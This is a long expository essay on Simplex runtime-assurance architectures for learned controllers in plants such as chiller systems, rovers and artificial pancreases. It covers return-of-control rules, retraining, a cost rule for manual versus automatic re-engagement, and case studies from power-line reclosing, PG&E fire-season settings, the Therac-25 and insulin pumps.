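Engineers call rapid back-and-forth switching "chatter". Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt on-board equipment and give passengers a rough ride. The usual fix is hysteresis, which means requiring more for a return than that the condition for leaving has cleared.

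Phan and colleagues propose two such return rules. Under the first, the monitor simulates the AI controller running the plant for T steps from the current state. The monitor returns control only if the forward condition is false now and stays false throughout the simulation.

This rule partly answers the objection that normal readings under the fallback controller are weak evidence of what will happen under the AI controller. In the earlier example of the blocked cooling tower, the AI controller ran too few fans and tripped after 40 minutes. With five-minute steps, an eight-step simulation could predict the next trip and prevent re-engagement, but only if the model included the blockage. A six-step simulation would cover only 30 minutes and miss the trip.

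The second rule keeps a margin from the states where a forward switch would occur. If π(s′) is the action that the AI controller would choose in state s′, and d measures the distance between two states, the rule is:

RSC(s) is true if inf{d(s, s′) : FSC(s′, π(s′)) is true} > ε

Here "inf" means the smallest distance to any such state, and ε is the margin the designer chooses. Phan and colleagues print a supremum, the largest distance, but this must be a mistake, because they describe the rule as requiring the plant to be far enough from the switching boundary. With the largest distance, a state where the forward condition already holds could pass the test if another such state were more than ε away.

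In their rover experiments, the margin is a distance. At the top speed of 0.8 m/s, the AI controller loses control if its next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves room for five steps at top speed. A rover that braked and stood still would never meet this condition, so the fallback controller stops the rover, turns it to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives it until there is enough room.

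Recent work on learned controllers uses similar solutions. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, balanced a real pendulum on a motor-driven arm. Their monitor calculates an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback controller is sure to recover. The system switches from the neural network to the fallback controller when the index reaches 1, and switches back only when the index falls below 0.1.

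The monitor can also wait for a fixed dwell time before returning control to the learned controller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of a planned path. They simulated the fallback controller from many starting positions and set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest it took to bring the robot back to the path. The wait slowed the robot, which averaged 0.49 m/s on a square track, compared with 0.73 m/s when the learned controller ran alone. Without the monitor, however, the robot strayed up to 1.375 m from the path.

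### Retraining the AI controller while it is out

An automatic return achieves little if the AI controller immediately repeats its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the fallback controller runs the plant. At each step, the AI controller proposes an action that the plant doesn't carry out. A simulation predicts the result, and the training program heavily penalizes the action if it would have triggered a forward switch. Otherwise, the reward depends on performance.

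The program could instead train the AI controller to copy the fallback controller, but the AI controller might then lose the performance that made it worth using. Replacing its bad actions with safe ones during training also works poorly. In a test on a simulated pendulum, controllers trained this way proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 trials, while controllers penalized for their own bad actions proposed none. A controller apparently has to learn from its mistakes, and the simulation lets it do so without risk to the plant.

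Phan and colleagues then ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The monitor took control away in 456 of those runs, and the fallback controller was in charge for 70,974 steps, each of which included one retraining update. To measure the effect, they tested the AI controller by itself from 1,000 starting positions:

| Version of the AI controller | Runs in which it would have lost control | Runs in which it reached the target |
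|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 |
| After about 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 872 |
| After about 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 907 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 |
| After 3 million more steps of initial training instead | 78 | 879 |

Retraining worked better than extra initial training because it focused on the situations where the controller had failed. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results don't show how well the improvement would carry over to a new site.

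The second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose dangerously, and the device can't remove insulin it has already delivered. Its fallback controller can only switch the pump off, so the monitor must act while switching off is still enough. The monitor returns control if a ten-step simulation triggers no forward switch.

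Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this AI controller. In the first 400 runs, the monitor took control away 250 times, and in the remaining 9,600 it never did. Tested by itself, the original controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 trials and the retrained one in none. The retrained controller also earned 2.9 times the average reward. The gain is impressive, but the original controller was very poor, and the results are for a simplified model of one patient between meals. Retraining an AI controller in a working plant, perhaps every day, raises further problems.

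### Why the return rule might not affect safety

According to Phan and colleagues, the choice of return rule "does not affect safety" because the monitor keeps checking every action after the AI controller returns. If the return was a mistake, the monitor takes control away again while the plant is still in R, and the fallback controller can recover from any state in R. A poor return rule would therefore cause more switches but no accidents.

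The claim applies only to rules that meet the requirement described earlier. The monitor applies the forward condition only if the AI controller was in charge at the previous step, so on the step when control returns, it applies only the return rule. The first action after the return is therefore safe only because the return rule excludes states where the forward condition holds.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, formally prove that a group of robots or other machines, each with its own monitor, stays safe under their switching rule if it starts in a recoverable state. The rule uses a function h that is positive in recoverable states and larger in safer ones. The advanced controller loses control when h is below λ, the most that h can fall in one step, and gets it back when h is above mλ, where m is greater than one.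 A larger m makes switching less frequent, but the proof doesn't depend on how large m is.

The theorem also holds regardless of how the advanced controller works. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major practical advantage, because engineers can change that controller without repeating the safety verification. The same applies to retraining. If an update makes the AI controller worse, it will be disengaged more often, but the plant should stay safe.

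In practice, every switch depends on equipment that can fail, so the return rule affects the risk. With hourly trips, as in the cooling tower example, a monitor that fails one time in a hundred would fail every few days. If a stricter return rule cut the trips to one a month, the monitor would fail about once in eight years. Both rules are equally safe in the proof because it assumes the monitor never fails.

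### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if the plant model is correct, the plant's state is fully known, the monitor is sound and the fallback controller works as verified. If a trip means one of these is no longer true, the proof doesn't support automatic return.

The monitor uses a model of the system to predict where an action will lead. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a safety guarantee is invalid if the real system differs significantly from its model. Phan and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments because the plant was itself a simulation.

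A prediction can fail, as it did for Jäger and colleagues' robot. They ran nearly 1.2 million simulations of the fallback controller and found that the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path if the monitor switched in time. In later tests with a deliberately undertrained AI controller, the robot strayed 0.936 m, because the track had sharp turns that the earlier simulations hadn't covered. That was still within its 1 m limit, and without the monitor it strayed 2.753 m under the same AI controller. But if the limit had been 0.9 m, the design would have appeared safe in the earlier simulations and the robot would have exceeded the limit in the later tests.

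Designers can prepare for some wrong assumptions by adding another fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) does this for a car that has to pull over. The first fallback brings the car safely to its stopping place if the surrounding vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them changes speed, a second fallback takes over, which guarantees only that the car avoids a collision. The paper proves both guarantees, but the second fallback has assumptions too, and the designers had to foresee which of the first fallback's assumptions might fail.

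The monitor also needs to know the plant's state. Phan and colleagues assume that it has this information, and note that reconstructing the state from partial measurements is prone to error. In the artificial pancreas, the state includes insulin under the skin and in the blood, which a glucose sensor doesn't measure. A false measurement can make the protection dangerous. The F-16 system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground if its navigation unit failed, so under its requirements it must not act when a supporting system has a fault.

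A working monitor may still leave out part of what the proof requires. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor checks the present state instead of predicting the next one. They explain that one bad action could in principle take the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts. They left out the prediction because the controller had little computing time and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. This was a reasonable engineering decision, but the evidence for its safety now comes from their tests, in which the pendulum never got beyond recovery, instead of from the proof.

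The fallback controller may be the hardest part to verify in a chiller plant. Operators usually trust a Sequence of Operations after years of use, without anyone having calculated the states from which it can recover. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the rule-based controller itself violated some of the limits. The designers of a Simplex system would have to correct those limits or show that the fallback controller can stay within them.

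The table applies the four assumptions to trips in a chiller plant:

| Cause of the trip | Assumption that fails | Does the proof still support automatic return? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI controller proposes a harmful setpoint | None | Yes |
| The network link to the AI controller fails and recovers | None, if the monitor and fallback controller don't need the link | Yes |
| Dirt blocks a cooling tower | Correct plant model | No |
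| A temperature sensor reads high | Full knowledge of the state | No |
| Someone has entered contradictory limits | Sound monitor | No |
| A fan that the fallback controller needs has failed | Working fallback controller | No |

The proof is therefore strongest when the AI controller caused the trip and weakest when the plant or its instruments did. An owner who distrusts AI might expect nearly the reverse, but the design exists to contain only one fault, a bad decision by the learned model.

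Retraining has the same weakness. If the tower is blocked but the simulation models a clean one, the AI controller may learn to run too few fans and then trip again when it returns.

The system would have to distinguish between these causes to use the proof safely. It could compare the model's predictions with the measurements and block the return of control when they don't match. Hobbs and colleagues describe a separate failure monitor that checks for failed or outdated sensor signals.

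A monitor that works as the proof requires switches to the fallback controller before the plant reaches a shutdown limit that the proof covers. If a chiller shuts down at such a limit, either one of the proof's assumptions has failed or the shutdown was spurious. In both cases something other than the AI controller needs attention, and the proof does not justify letting the AI controller return automatically.

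A Simplex design can also require a person to return control. Hobbs and colleagues list this option, in which a human operator first assesses the problem. Nesti and colleagues tested two machines. The first is a pendulum whose motion they could describe with equations, and control returns to its neural network automatically. The second is a rover that drives along a corridor, where people can put obstacles that no equation predicts. They set the rover's safety distances by experiment. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. A human operator must acknowledge such a stop before the neural network can drive again.

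## The cost of waiting for a person

An operator standing beside the rover can acknowledge its stop within seconds. But if a chiller plant loses its AI controller at 10 p.m., nobody may be there to restore it until 6 a.m. The fourth premise of the argument for manual re-engagement is that such a wait does less harm than mistakenly returning control to the AI.

### What the wait costs

Suppose a chiller plant draws 1,000 kW, electricity costs €0.10 per kWh, and the AI controller saves 10%, roughly what Luo and colleagues measured. Each hour under the fallback controller after a trip then costs an extra €10, or €80 over an eight-hour night.

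The output lost after a shutdown trip can cost thousands of times more per hour. The loss may not be steady. Kenexis notes that a plant may lose no production if operators restart a tripped heater quickly enough, which puts them under pressure to hurry.

Some of the time spent waiting for a person would be needed anyway. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024) says that a process needs an operational readiness review after a shutdown for any reason, partly because valves may no longer be in their previous positions. If that review takes an hour, a manual reset at the end adds almost no delay.

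Start-ups are also dangerous. By 2005, the CSB, the US agency for chemical accident investigations, had investigated 38 major incidents since 1998 (CSB, 2005). Three of them happened during the start-up of continuous process equipment, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) lists reasons start-ups go wrong, including hand valves in the wrong position, inexact instructions, pressure to resume production, and tired operators who have little practice with the procedure.

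The commonly quoted rates are weaker evidence. A later CSB digest repeats an estimate that incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as in normal operation, but the estimate comes from a 1995 book that used 1992 loss data. The digest also cites *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers. They write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in start-ups, shutdowns and other unusual operations, but has more than half its incidents then. If so, incidents are at least nine times as frequent during unusual operations as during normal ones. However, the engineers took their figure from a 1998 review, and their definition of unusual operations includes runaway reactions and leaks, which are themselves incidents.

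A plant also has to start up again after a shutdown trip whether a person or an automatic system resets it. Start-up risk is therefore a reason not to wait for a person only if the delay makes the start-up harder, perhaps because a furnace has gone cold or the crew has worked past the end of its shift. It can equally be a reason not to restart automatically, because if the cause of the trip is still present, the plant will trip again and need a second start-up.

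Waiting may also strain staff. A Sequence of Operations needs little attention, but in some plants the operators have to do part of the AI controller's work by hand. They can't recalculate twelve setpoints every five minutes, so they will probably choose cautious values and leave them alone. The longer this lasts, the more tired they get, and the CSB warns that people are poor judges of their own fatigue.

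### A decision rule

A simple calculation can compare these costs with the risk of a wrong return. It needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that the cause persists although the readings are normal again.
- d is the chance that the operator detects a persisting cause and acts on it.
- H is the cost of returning into that cause.
- c is the hourly cost of staying out.
- T is the number of extra hours that waiting for a person adds.

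With automatic return, the expected cost is qH. With manual return, the operator misses a share 1 − d of the persisting causes, and the owner also pays for the wait, so the expected cost is q(1 − d)H + cT. Manual return is therefore cheaper when

q·d·H > c·T

The table applies the rule to three invented cases. After the shutdown trip, automatic return means that the system also restarts the plant.

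| | Fallback trip | Shutdown trip | Fallback trip, careless operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cause persists (q) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the operator detects it (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cost of returning into it (H) | €20,000 | €1 million | €20,000 |
| Hourly cost of staying out (c) | €10 | €50,000 | €10 |
| Extra hours (T) | 8 | 0.75 | 8 |
| Expected harm avoided (q·d·H) | €500 | €25,000 | €50 |
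| Cost of waiting (c·T) | €80 | €37,500 | €80 |
| Cheaper choice | Manual return | Automatic return | Automatic return |

The rule favours a person in the fallback case, even though less can go wrong there. The possible damage is 50 times higher after the shutdown trip, but each hour of waiting costs 5,000 times more. The owner could wait up to 50 hours in the fallback case before automatic return became cheaper, but only half an hour in the shutdown case. Putting an operator on site who can inspect the equipment in 20 minutes would therefore make the rule favour a person there too.

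The last column shows how much the result depends on the operator. If the operator presses the button almost without looking, the owner pays €80 for a check worth €50. With the other figures unchanged, the operator has to detect at least 8% of persisting causes for the wait to be worth its cost.

The result also depends on how many trips are spurious. The earlier AI controller with one limit set too tight had 120 spurious trips and one real one in ten years, so q is at most 1 in 121. This reduces the benefit of a careful operator from €500 to about €83, barely more than the cost of waiting. But an operator who investigates a few of those trips might get the limit corrected, which would save about €960 a year in waiting. The rule leaves out that benefit because it covers only one trip at a time.

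Few owners know q or d well enough to trust a close result, so the rule is more useful for finding which estimate matters. In the fallback case, manual return would still be cheaper if q were a fifth as large, but in the shutdown case, raising q from 5% to 8% changes which option is cheaper.

### Why the sum can't decide alone

If someone could be hurt, a favourable cost comparison isn't enough to justify an automatic restart. Suppose a robot cell loses €200 of production each time a worker has to walk over and reset it, and the chance that somebody is still inside is one in 100,000. Even if the worker always checked the cell first, the comparison would favour an automatic restart unless the owner valued a death at more than €20 million. Under ISO 13849-1, that calculation is irrelevant because an automatic restart is allowed only if the hazard is impossible.

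Such a rule makes sense because the worker bears the risk, while the owner receives the savings and also estimates q. An estimate of one in 100,000 can easily be wrong by a factor of ten without anyone noticing for years. The safety requirements should therefore come first, and the owner can use the sum to choose among the designs they permit. In the shutdown example, automatic return may be unacceptable even if it is €12,500 cheaper.

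### Power lines that reclose by themselves

Electric utilities have faced this choice for decades. When a branch touches an overhead line or lightning strikes the line, current leaves its normal path and a protective device cuts the power. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook* explains that most such faults are brief and don't recur when the device restores power. T&D World, a trade magazine, puts the share at up to 80%. Other estimates reach 90%, though the research behind them is old.

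T&D World reports that before automatic reclosing, a worker drove to the tripped breaker, almost always found nothing wrong with it, and restored the power. Customers had no electricity during the drive.

A recloser is a breaker, often on a pole, that restores power automatically. According to PAC Basics' *How Do Reclosers Work?*, it usually waits up to five seconds before the first attempt, 10 to 20 seconds before the second and 10 to 30 seconds before the third. The pauses give a branch time to fall off the line. EE Power reports that modern controls allow up to four attempts before the recloser locks out, and that the count resets once the line has stayed free of faults for a set time.

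The decision rule explains why this works on most days. Suppose a line serves 1,000 customers who each lose €10 per hour without power, and a crew needs two hours to inspect it. Waiting for the crew costs €20,000. If one fault in five persists and the crew finds half of those, the inspection pays only if restoring power into a fault would cost more than €200,000. On a wet day, restoring power into a fault might cause a little wear. On a dry, windy day, one such attempt in a hundred might start a fire that does €50 million of damage. H is then €500,000, so the inspection is worthwhile.

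*Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023) reports that the power grid accounted for 10% of wildfire ignitions from 2015 to 2020 but 70% of the damage, or $17.5 billion. The average grid ignition was therefore about 21 times as costly as the average ignition from other causes. The paper attributes much of the problem to weather, because the heat, dry air and wind that spread a fire also make equipment more likely to fail.

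### Fire season in California

California's utilities therefore disable automatic reclosing on many lines in fire season. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, also uses fast-trip settings, which make the protective devices more sensitive and cut the power sooner. According to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026), these settings cover 46,000 miles of line and about two million customers. After a trip, workers normally patrol the line before restoring power, and the average outage lasted 137 minutes in 2025.

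The table gives PG&E's ignitions before and after it introduced the settings. The middle column adds up Filsinger's counts by fire size:

| Year | Fast-trip settings in high fire-threat districts | Ignitions there that spread at least a metre | All ignitions from PG&E equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 147 | 950 |
| 2019 | None | 116 | 896 |
| 2020 | None | 151 | 957 |
| 2021 | About half the area | 132 | 1,382 |
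| 2022 | Whole area | 87 | 983 |
| 2023 | Whole area | 64 | 801 |
| 2024 | Whole area | 95 | 1,011 |
| 2025 | Whole area | 58 | 879 |

In the high-threat districts, the yearly average fell by 45%, from 138 before 2021 to 76 afterward. Across the whole company, the average barely changed, which makes sense because PG&E turns the settings on only where and when the fire risk is high.

During those years, PG&E also cleared more vegetation, buried some lines, insulated others and shut lines off before dangerous weather. It reports working on more than 1.3 million trees in 2025 alone. The weather that year was also milder. After adjusting for weather, PG&E estimates the reduction under high-risk conditions at 69% compared with 2018 to 2020, although the summary of Filsinger's report gives 65%. Neither figure separates the effect of the settings from that of the tree work.

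Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, tried to separate them. They trained a model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to predict how risky each circuit would have been on each day without the new measures. They then compared high-risk days before and after the settings came in, allowing for vegetation work, buried lines and planned shutoffs. The settings cut ignitions from vegetation by 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%. The interval doesn't account for possible errors in the risk model.

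Even this careful estimate doesn't isolate the value of waiting for a person, because the new settings also cut power to PG&E's lines faster. A faster trip reduces the energy in the first spark, while a patrol can only prevent a second one.

The evidence on patrols is thinner. PG&E judged that 45 of the 217 outages triggered in 2025 by a related system, which detects fallen wires, had probably prevented an ignition. That is about one worthwhile trip in five, compared with 1 in 121 for the badly set AI controller. But PG&E couldn't identify a cause for 32% of its fast-trip outages. In five of the 39 ignitions from 2025 that Filsinger reviewed, someone had restored power to a line on which vegetation had already caused a fault. Patrols miss some faults, but nobody can calculate d without a count of the faults that patrols find.

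Outages also endanger people, and Filsinger mentions those who depend on medical devices, air conditioning or electric well pumps. The average PG&E customer was without power for 96 minutes in 2015, 276 in 2024 and 224 in 2025, excluding short interruptions and major disasters. Filsinger attributes the long-term rise partly to fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs, and partly to investment shifting away from reliability. Energy Safety (2024), California's regulator for this work, told PG&E to evaluate how the settings themselves affect safety. Warner and colleagues put a price on lost power and included it in their costs, with separate values for customers who use medical devices. They found the settings much cheaper per building saved than burying lines, but acknowledged that single price estimates have shortcomings.

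A utility can also shorten the wait without skipping the patrol. PG&E has installed about 20,000 Gridscope sensors, which help crews find the fault. *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* associates them with outages that are typically 16% shorter and with 48% fewer ignitions while fast-trip settings are on. In the rule, the sensors reduce T and probably also raise d.

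### When reaching the reset is dangerous

At some sites, the journey is the largest cost of waiting. If each visit to an unstaffed pumping station requires a €5,000 helicopter flight, the fallback trip in the first column of the table no longer justifies a visit, because the check is worth only €500. Any danger to the people travelling also counts against the visit. Crossing an icy plant to lift a frozen latch may expose an operator to more risk than the latch guards against.

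After a fallback trip, the owner of such a site can leave the AI controller off until the next planned visit, which costs €3,360 if the visit is two weeks away. The owner can also have an operator re-engage it remotely, if the operator has information beyond the software's own readings. After a shutdown trip, the owner can also move the reset to the control room, as many process plants have done.

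A safe state can become dangerous if it lasts too long. Kenexis gives the example of an electrolyser, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the pressure on the hydrogen side gets too high, the safety system opens a vent to the air. This is safe at first, but once enough hydrogen has escaped, air can flow back in through the vent and create an explosive mixture. The safety system should therefore close the vent by itself, as the exception clause in IEC 61511 permits. Kenexis considers such cases rare, perhaps one in a hundred safety functions or far fewer.

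### One automatic retry, then lockout

As a compromise, many designs let the system try once by itself and then require a person, which limits the damage if the cause persists. Suppose that in the example of the blocked cooling tower, where the plant trips every hour, each failed return costs €300 in wear and disturbance. With unlimited returns, the problem might go unnoticed for three days, and the plant would trip 72 times at a total cost of €21,600. With q at 0.05 and d at 0.5, a careful operator would save €540 on average, well above the €80 cost of waiting. If the system allows only one retry, the damage is €300 and the operator's check before that retry is worth only €7.50.

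An automatic retry is therefore a good choice when a single failure does little harm and most of the damage comes from repeated failures. If the first failure could wreck a compressor or start a fire, a retry is a bad choice, because the limit on retries takes effect only after that failure. An automatic retry also does not satisfy a machinery standard that requires a person to re-engage the controller.

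The designer must also decide how long permission for a retry lasts. NERC (2009), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes reclosing logic that waits indefinitely for acceptable conditions. This logic can help restore the grid after a major disturbance, but it may also reclose a line when nobody expects it. An AI controller with the same logic might re-engage on Sunday after a trip on Friday, when technicians had already started work on a pump. To avoid this, the system could cancel the retry if conditions haven't recovered within an hour.

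PG&E tested a version of this compromise in three divisions in 2025. It normally decides once a day which lines need fast-trip settings, but rain may reduce the fire risk a few hours later. Under the pilot, field staff could check the latest weather and, if the risk was now low, restore power once without a patrol. If the line tripped again, they followed the normal patrol procedure. A person still gave the command, and skipping the patrol is sensible when H has fallen and T is long.

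Filsinger reports 11 successful uses. Two restored power in under five minutes, and the other nine averaged about 21 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for all fast-trip outages. The report doesn't give the number of unsuccessful attempts, so the pilot provides little evidence of how often the cause persisted. PG&E hasn't yet decided whether to extend the pilot.

### Keeping the fallback controller usable

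All the calculations for fallback trips assume that the fallback controller works well enough to be left running. If the owner replaces a chiller and retunes only the AI controller, the Sequence of Operations may still contain the old chiller's limits. If it does, the hourly cost of waiting rises well above €10, and the operator has a strong reason to restore the AI controller without checking anything.

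Staff can lose the necessary skills, just as plant crews forget how to do a rare start-up. In 2008, a vessel exploded and killed two people at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia while operators were restarting a pesticide unit with a new control system. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the operators hadn't had enough training on the system and that nobody had properly tested and calibrated the equipment. A fallback controller is just as unfamiliar to someone who has never run the plant with it, even if it is older than the AI controller.

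The simplest remedy is to run the chiller plant under its fallback controller for one day a month, which costs about €240 in lost savings. The owner finds out whether the fallback rules still suit the equipment, and new operators get practice while nothing is wrong. If some setpoints need manual control, the supervisor can record how long the shift takes to get the plant steady and how many people it needs. The energy meter also gives a current value for c, which the owner would otherwise have to take from the AI controller's original sales estimate.

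## Whether the operator really checks

The argument for manual re-engagement assumes that operators look for the cause of a trip before restoring the AI controller. An energy meter can measure the extra energy used while waiting for an operator, but not whether the operator investigates. If an operator investigates one trip in six and finds the cause half the time when it is still present, the detection rate d in the earlier decision rule is about 8%, which barely justifies the wait in the fallback example.

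### Complacency and habituation

Complacency is too little checking of automation that usually works. A complacent operator notices the trip, assumes the AI controller is probably fine and turns to something else. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal. A habituated operator hardly takes in the trip message and may clear it without thinking about what it means.

Frequent spurious trips make operators more likely to trust the controller and overlook the trip message. Suppose one badly set limit trips a chiller plant's AI controller once a day. After three months, the operator has re-engaged it about 90 times without harm. When a real fault then produces the same message, nothing prompts the operator to respond differently.

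Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this subject in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automation for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave volunteers a simulated cockpit where they had to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic monitor that sometimes missed engine faults. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those whose monitor had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. When supervising the monitor was the only task, people noticed failures well whether or not its reliability varied. A remote operator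 responsible for thirty buildings is therefore more likely to become complacent than one with a single plant and little else to do.

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people choose between manual and automatic control. Volunteers ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch parts of it between the two modes, while the experimenters introduced faults. Trust in the automation fell after a fault and recovered gradually. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant manually. But neither trust nor self-confidence shows that a fault has gone, so an operator who feels unsure of the manual controls may restore a faulty AI controller, and a confident one may leave a sound controller off. In a chiller plant, the fallback controller handles most of the control, so the operator's own skill probably matters less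 than it did in the experiment.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine treated shallow tissue with an electron beam and deeper tissue with X-rays. To make the X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a concentrated beam could reach the patient. The previous model had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but for the Therac-25 AECL relied largely on software.

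The machine could stop itself in two ways. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, explains that a "treatment suspend" required a complete reset of the machine. After a "treatment pause", the operator only had to press P, for "proceed", and treatment resumed with the same settings. The machine allowed up to five such pauses before it suspended treatment.

Operators had learned to regard these stops as harmless. Many messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If a proper check had taken five minutes, checking all 40 would have taken more than three hours.

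At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds and showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed P, as was normal practice, and the same thing happened. After four retries, the machine suspended treatment. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. She died of her cancer that November. Had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

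The following March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected the entry. The screen showed the correction, but the machine kept some of its X-ray settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P. According to Leveson and Turner, the patient was already getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

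Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She went straight into the room instead of pressing P. She also knew about the earlier patient, so the intercom may not have been the only reason she checked. Still, the two cases suggest that an operator is much more likely to check when something other than the usual message indicates trouble.

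Her response couldn't save the patient, because the first exposure was already fatal. The resume key was therefore not the basic cause of the accidents. Leveson and Turner blame poor software engineering and a machine whose safety depended on that software, and they call the user interface "a side issue".

Pressing P to resume treatment made at least one accident worse. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, was due to receive 86 rads. The machine paused after five or six seconds and showed no dose, so the operator pressed P. AECL's measurements suggest that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so resuming roughly doubled the overdose. The patient died in April from complications related to the overdose.

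Careful checks could also miss the fault. After the first accident in Tyler, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and another firm ruled out an electrical fault. The clinic returned the machine to service on 7 April, and four days later it had another accident. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, discovered that the fault appeared when someone edited the settings fast enough.

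For an AI controller, the equivalent would be to reproduce the conditions before the trip, including what people had just entered. If the controller works when an engineer tests it only under current conditions, the cause of the trip may still be present.

### When people leave a sound controller off

An operator may also leave an AI controller off when nothing is wrong with it. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish "disuse", neglecting automation that would have helped, from "misuse", relying on automation too much. Both can be dangerous. In their hazard analysis for nuclear reactors, Mascherona and colleagues include the case where an operator fails to give control to the machine in a phase that only the machine can handle safely. They list both too little and too much trust in automation among the causes. In the earlier chiller example, the danger is small, but each day without the AI controller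 costs €240.

Insulin pumps provide the best measurements of disuse. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial "hybrid closed loop" pump, one that automates only part of the treatment. Its automatic mode set the background insulin using a glucose sensor, while the user entered carbohydrates and glucose readings for the extra doses (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019, *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*). The user also had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever prompted (*Current Diabetes Technology*).

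If a safety check failed, the pump could leave automatic mode, and the user often had to act before it resumed. This resembles a fallback trip with manual re-engagement, but the pump's controller isn't an AI controller in the sense used here, because it uses the same kind of fixed formula as a PID block.

*10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* reports 8.4 exits from automatic mode per week in the first two weeks among children and adolescents, and 4.2 in the third month. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* gives the same exit figures, probably for the same group, and follows them for longer. The table compares them with users of the successor system, the MiniMed 780G, for which *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* gives trial results and *Real-World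 Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* gives data from everyday use:

| System and users | Exits from automatic mode per week | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 670G, children and adolescents, first two weeks | 8.4 | Above 85% |
| 670G, the same group, third month | 4.2 | Above 85% |
| Successor system, adolescents and adults in a trial | 1.2 | Above 94% |
| 780G, 4,120 users in everyday life | 0.9 | 94% |

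The children in the first two rows had structured training, and their use of automatic mode stayed above 85% for a year. Other groups used it less. In a US study of 276 people on the 670G, reported by the medical news site the limbic, those under 18 used it 71% of the time, equivalent to about two days a week without it, and their use fell over the year. People aged 60 or over used it 85% of the time.

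Some users gave up automatic mode entirely. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started on a hybrid closed-loop pump. Six stopped using automatic mode within six months and four more stopped later, for a total of 14%. Average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months.

These figures suggest that frequent exits discourage people from using automation, but they don't prove it. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* warns that differences between the users limit such comparisons. The FLAIR study avoided part of this problem by comparing the 670G directly with its successor in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the successor produced fewer alerts and kept glucose in the target range for longer, without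 increasing time at dangerously low levels. But the successor also had a better control algorithm, so users had more than one reason to prefer it.

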